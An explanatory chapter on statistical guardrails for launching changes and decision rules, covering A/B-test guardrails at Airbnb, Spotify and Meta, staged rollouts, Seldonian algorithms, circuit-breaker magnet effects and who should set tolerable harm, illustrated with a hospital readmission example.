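Airbnb uses guardrails to stop one team's change from damaging another team's results. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three. The first flags a change if the estimated drop in a measure exceeds a threshold t. The second requires enough data, for example a standard error below 0.8t. The third, for especially sensitive measures such as revenue, flags any statistically significant drop, however small. The system flagged about 25 experiments a month, and Airbnb stopped about five of them after review.

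With a standard error of 0.8t, the first two guardrails flag a harmless change about 11% of the time and miss a change that really lowers the measure by t half the time. Those error rates may be acceptable for a website where people review the flagged cases and can reverse a launch, but they would be too high for a guardrail on deaths.

Most changes affect several measures at once, and an organisation needs a rule for combining them. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the one used at the music service Spotify. A team should launch a change only if:

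- at least one of the measures it hopes to improve has significantly improved
- every guardrail measure passes a non-inferiority test
- no measure has significantly worsened
- no check on the quality of the experiment has failed.

A team trying to increase music listening might use podcast listening and app crashes as guardrails. Because a change has to pass every guardrail, adding more makes it harder for a good change to pass and does not make it easier for a harmful one. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%.

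Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of wrongly rejecting a good change among the tests. With ten guardrails, a good change needs a 98.2% chance of passing each test to have at least an 80% chance of passing them all, which requires about 2.3 times as many users. An organisation that adds many guardrails without enlarging its tests will therefore reject most of its good ideas.

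Spotify requires its teams to include some guardrails and recommends defining them before an experiment starts. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) attributes the 42% to guardrails that detected harm, but later includes changes that simply failed to improve their target, so the share that guardrails alone stopped is unclear. The article appeared on a site that sells Spotify's testing software. Rydberg advises teams to discuss a change that crosses a guardrail rather than reject it automatically. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommender system that AI agents help to improve, in which severe deterioration blocks a change automatically, a moderate signal goes to human reviewers, and some measures are only watched.

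Newer work at Meta replaces pass-or-fail tests with an estimate of the expected damage. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, consider changes that should have no effect on users, such as moving to new software. Many companies approve these if the confidence interval for the effect includes zero, and so the less data a team collects, the easier it is to get approval. Let m be the estimated effect, with negative values meaning harm, and s its standard error. The *expected loss* counts possible harm and ignores possible gains:

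Expected loss = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the height of the normal curve. Suppose two changes both have an estimated effect of zero. If the standard error is 1%, the expected loss is 0.4%. If it is 3%, the expected loss is 1.2%. Both confidence intervals include zero, but the second change is riskier because much less is known about it. Conversely, a huge test might find a drop of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.04%. The usual rule would block that change, although the expected loss is only 0.1%.

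Alcain and colleagues block changes with an expected loss above 1% and send those between 0.3% and 1% for review. The 1% limit reproduced all 17 past decisions by an expert committee. This is weak evidence for the limit, because Alcain and colleagues chose it to fit those decisions and the committee had blocked only three changes. A simpler limit, on the probability of any harm, fitted the 17 decisions equally well. The two limits lead to different decisions when some experiments are much noisier than others.

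All of these methods can give wrong results if the treated cases affect the untreated ones, as when visits take nurses away from other patients. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) tests a method for such settings that can select no option when there isn't enough evidence that any of them meets the guardrail.

### Limiting the rule itself

An alarm limits how long harm continues. An organisation can also limit how much harm is possible by introducing the rule in stages. The hospital could visit 200 flagged patients, wait a month for the last of their outcomes, and extend follow-up only if fewer than 25% were readmitted. If visits raised the risk by ten points, the first stage would cause 20 extra readmissions. If the nurses kept visiting new patients during the wait, the total would be about 37. If follow-up works, pausing would lead to about 17 readmissions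 that visits would have prevented.

Websites can go through these stages much faster. In *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues describe a system that produces near real-time results for only the first 24 hours of an experiment. A day is enough to catch major faults, and slower, more complete analysis then takes over. However, no early stage can reveal every effect. For example, displacement may appear only after the hospital expands the programme.

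Stages can also follow a formula. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, begin with a very cautious threshold and loosen it a little at a time, collecting new data after each step. The next threshold is acceptable only if

estimated loss + statistical margin + τ × (size of the step) ≤ tolerable loss

The third term allows for people's reactions to the new threshold, which the existing data can't contain. Suppose a lender tolerates a 5% loss. It estimates from current data that loosening the credit threshold by five points would produce a loss of 3%, with a statistical margin of one point. If the lender sets τ at 0.2, the allowance for reactions is 0.2 × 5, or one point, which brings the total to exactly 5%. A six-point step would exceed the limit even if the estimated loss stayed the same, because the allowance would rise to 1.2 points.

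With enough data, this procedure keeps every step within the tolerable loss with high probability. But τ has to be larger than the true strength of people's reactions, which the lender doesn't know. Li and colleagues suggest estimating that strength from knowledge of the field. The method also needs a starting point that causes no loss. The lender can start by refusing everybody, but the hospital has no such option, because visiting nobody leaves 600 flagged patients coming back each year.

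A related approach, *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the new rule close to the old one by limiting the factor by which it can raise the probability of any action. If nurses used to visit 20% of a certain kind of patient and the limit is a factor of two, the new rule can visit at most 40% of them. This preserves overlap, because no one in the old records counts as more than two people when analysts reweight them. The method uses data from the old rule to choose the largest factor that keeps the expected loss within the tolerance, with a margin for uncertainty. The search starts with the most cautious factor, and a factor qualifies only if every more cautious one also passes.

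Prinster and colleagues prove that this works even when a system's earlier choices determine which data it sees next, but they assume that the world responds to a given action as it did before. The method therefore covers a rule that changes whom the nurses visit, but not patients who learn to exaggerate their symptoms. It also would not have helped at the hospital's launch, because nobody had received routine visits and any multiple of the earlier visit rate would have been zero.

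The best-known algorithms that allow a change only if harm is improbable are the *Seldonian* algorithms, from the 2019 *Science* paper *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* by Philip Thomas and colleagues. According to *AI Safety*, the researchers' own summary at UMass, the user defines undesirable behaviour and sets its highest acceptable probability. The algorithm then returns either a rule that meets this requirement or "No Solution Found".

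A Seldonian algorithm usually splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate rule and the other to calculate a cautious upper limit on the harm, so chance results that favored the candidate in the first part can't also help it pass. The hospital's pilot can serve as the second part if it played no role in choosing the type of follow-up. The estimated change in readmissions is −10 points with a standard error of about 3.8, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is −3.8 points. Follow-up therefore passes a requirement not to raise readmissions. If the requirement is a reduction of at least five points, the result is "No Solution Found", and the hospital needs a larger pilot.

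In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 students on a four-point scale. The errors of three standard methods differed between men and women by about 0.3 points on average, to the women's disadvantage. The Seldonian versions kept the difference below the permitted 0.05. In another experiment, an algorithm adjusted the settings of an insulin pump and was required not to make dangerously low blood sugar more frequent.

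Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, extend the method to later effects, such as a loan applicant's savings two years after a decision. They estimate these effects by reweighting old decisions, so they need overlap between the old and new models. Their guarantee also requires that a decision has the same effect on the same kind of person whichever model made it, and that the world has not changed since the organisation collected the data. They admit that the last condition is hard to believe when the data take years to collect.

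Feedback loops can violate the last two conditions, because displacement can change a decision's effect and people can adapt to the new model. The guarantee can then fail even if the algorithm made no statistical error. The risk of harm also accumulates over repeated updates. If a hospital adopted a new rule every month, with an independent 5% chance of harm each time, it could have up to a 46% chance of adopting at least one harmful rule in a year.

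### When a guardrail changes what it guards

People react to guardrails as well as to predictions. On 1 January 2016 China introduced a *circuit breaker*, which halts stock trading after a large price movement. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell through both limits on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from 8 January.

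One explanation is a *magnet effect*. As prices approach the limit, investors fear that they will be unable to sell, so they sell at once and push prices to the limit. The Chinese regulator cited this effect when it suspended the mechanism. On both days the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of reopening, which fits the explanation. The effect also arises in the model that Hui Chen and colleagues present in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), where a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile as they near the limit and more likely to reach it.

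But the market might have fallen anyway. Investors had just received weak manufacturing figures, the currency was losing value, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index had fallen more than 8% in a day in both July and August 2015, when there was no circuit breaker, and it fell about 6% on 26 January 2016, after the circuit breaker was suspended. We can't separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the news using the two days when the index crossed it.

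Evidence from other markets is mixed. A 2003 study by David Cho and colleagues of price limits on individual shares in Taiwan found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, with only weak evidence for the lower one. A 2007 study by David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange. In March 2020 the American circuit breaker stopped trading four times after falls of 7%, and prices never reached the second limit at 13%. An industry working group found no significant magnet effect. The American limits are much further apart than China's were, which may have mattered. A magnet effect is therefore plausible for China but unproven.

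The hospital's guardrail could cause a similar problem. Suppose follow-up works, but a false alarm makes the nurses lose faith in it, and they visit only half of the flagged patients. The readmission rate among all flagged patients then rises to 25%. If the hospital's next check includes everyone it meant to visit, there is an even chance of another alarm, which would seem to confirm the first. The log of visits would show that half of the patients were never visited. The hospital could also keep early alarms within the quality team until it has looked for a cause.

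People can also game the measure. Suppose follow-up does nothing and 60 of 200 visited patients return, a rate of 30%. If staff keep 12 of the 60 under observation without formally admitting them, the recorded rate is 24%, and no alarm goes off. The count can also be inflated unintentionally. Feng and colleagues note that emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit patients whom the model has labelled high-risk. Counting every return to hospital, admitted or not, would deal with the first problem, and hiding the label from emergency staff would reduce the second.

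A company team that wants to launch a change can repeat a test until it passes. A harmful change with a 20% chance of passing each test has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Alcain and colleagues call this a "safe" winner's curse and suggest correcting it with the shrinkage method of Mudd and colleagues. They also want every team to use the same standard calculation, so that a team can't understate the uncertainty in its own results. A simpler protection is to record and count every attempt.

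### Who decides how much harm is tolerable

Analysts can calculate the error rates for a limit once someone has chosen the tolerable loss, but they can't derive that choice from statistics. The hospital could prevent 120 readmissions overall while causing 80 among the patients who lose nursing time. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the hospital owes to the 8,000 patients who receive no visits and may never learn that their clinics lost nurses.

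Analysts sometimes choose a margin because it is convenient. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for automated decisions, uses a margin of two percentage points and states that this reflects the precision of its measurements, not how serious an error would be. It recommends a smaller margin for anyone for whom a wrong action is much more serious. At the hospital, a two-point margin for clinic patients would be far easier to test than a one-point margin. But two points would mean 160 extra readmissions a year, and a shortage of data doesn't make them more acceptable.

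In Alcain and colleagues' approach, a central board decides how much loss the company will accept in return for faster engineering. This prevents each team from setting its own limit, and it works well when the company bears the loss. It is less suitable when the harm falls on people outside the company, because the board would be trading their losses for the company's gains. European law requires providers of high-risk systems to define thresholds in advance, but it does not specify how much harm a threshold should allow.

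At the hospital, the model's developers and the managers who promised 200 fewer readmissions both have an interest in a loose limit. They should supply the forecasts and error rates, but the medical leadership should set the tolerable loss, because it is responsible for both flagged and unflagged patients. It should set the limit together with representatives of both groups before the first visit, and publish its reasons so that anyone who later wants to relax the limit has to argue against those reasons.
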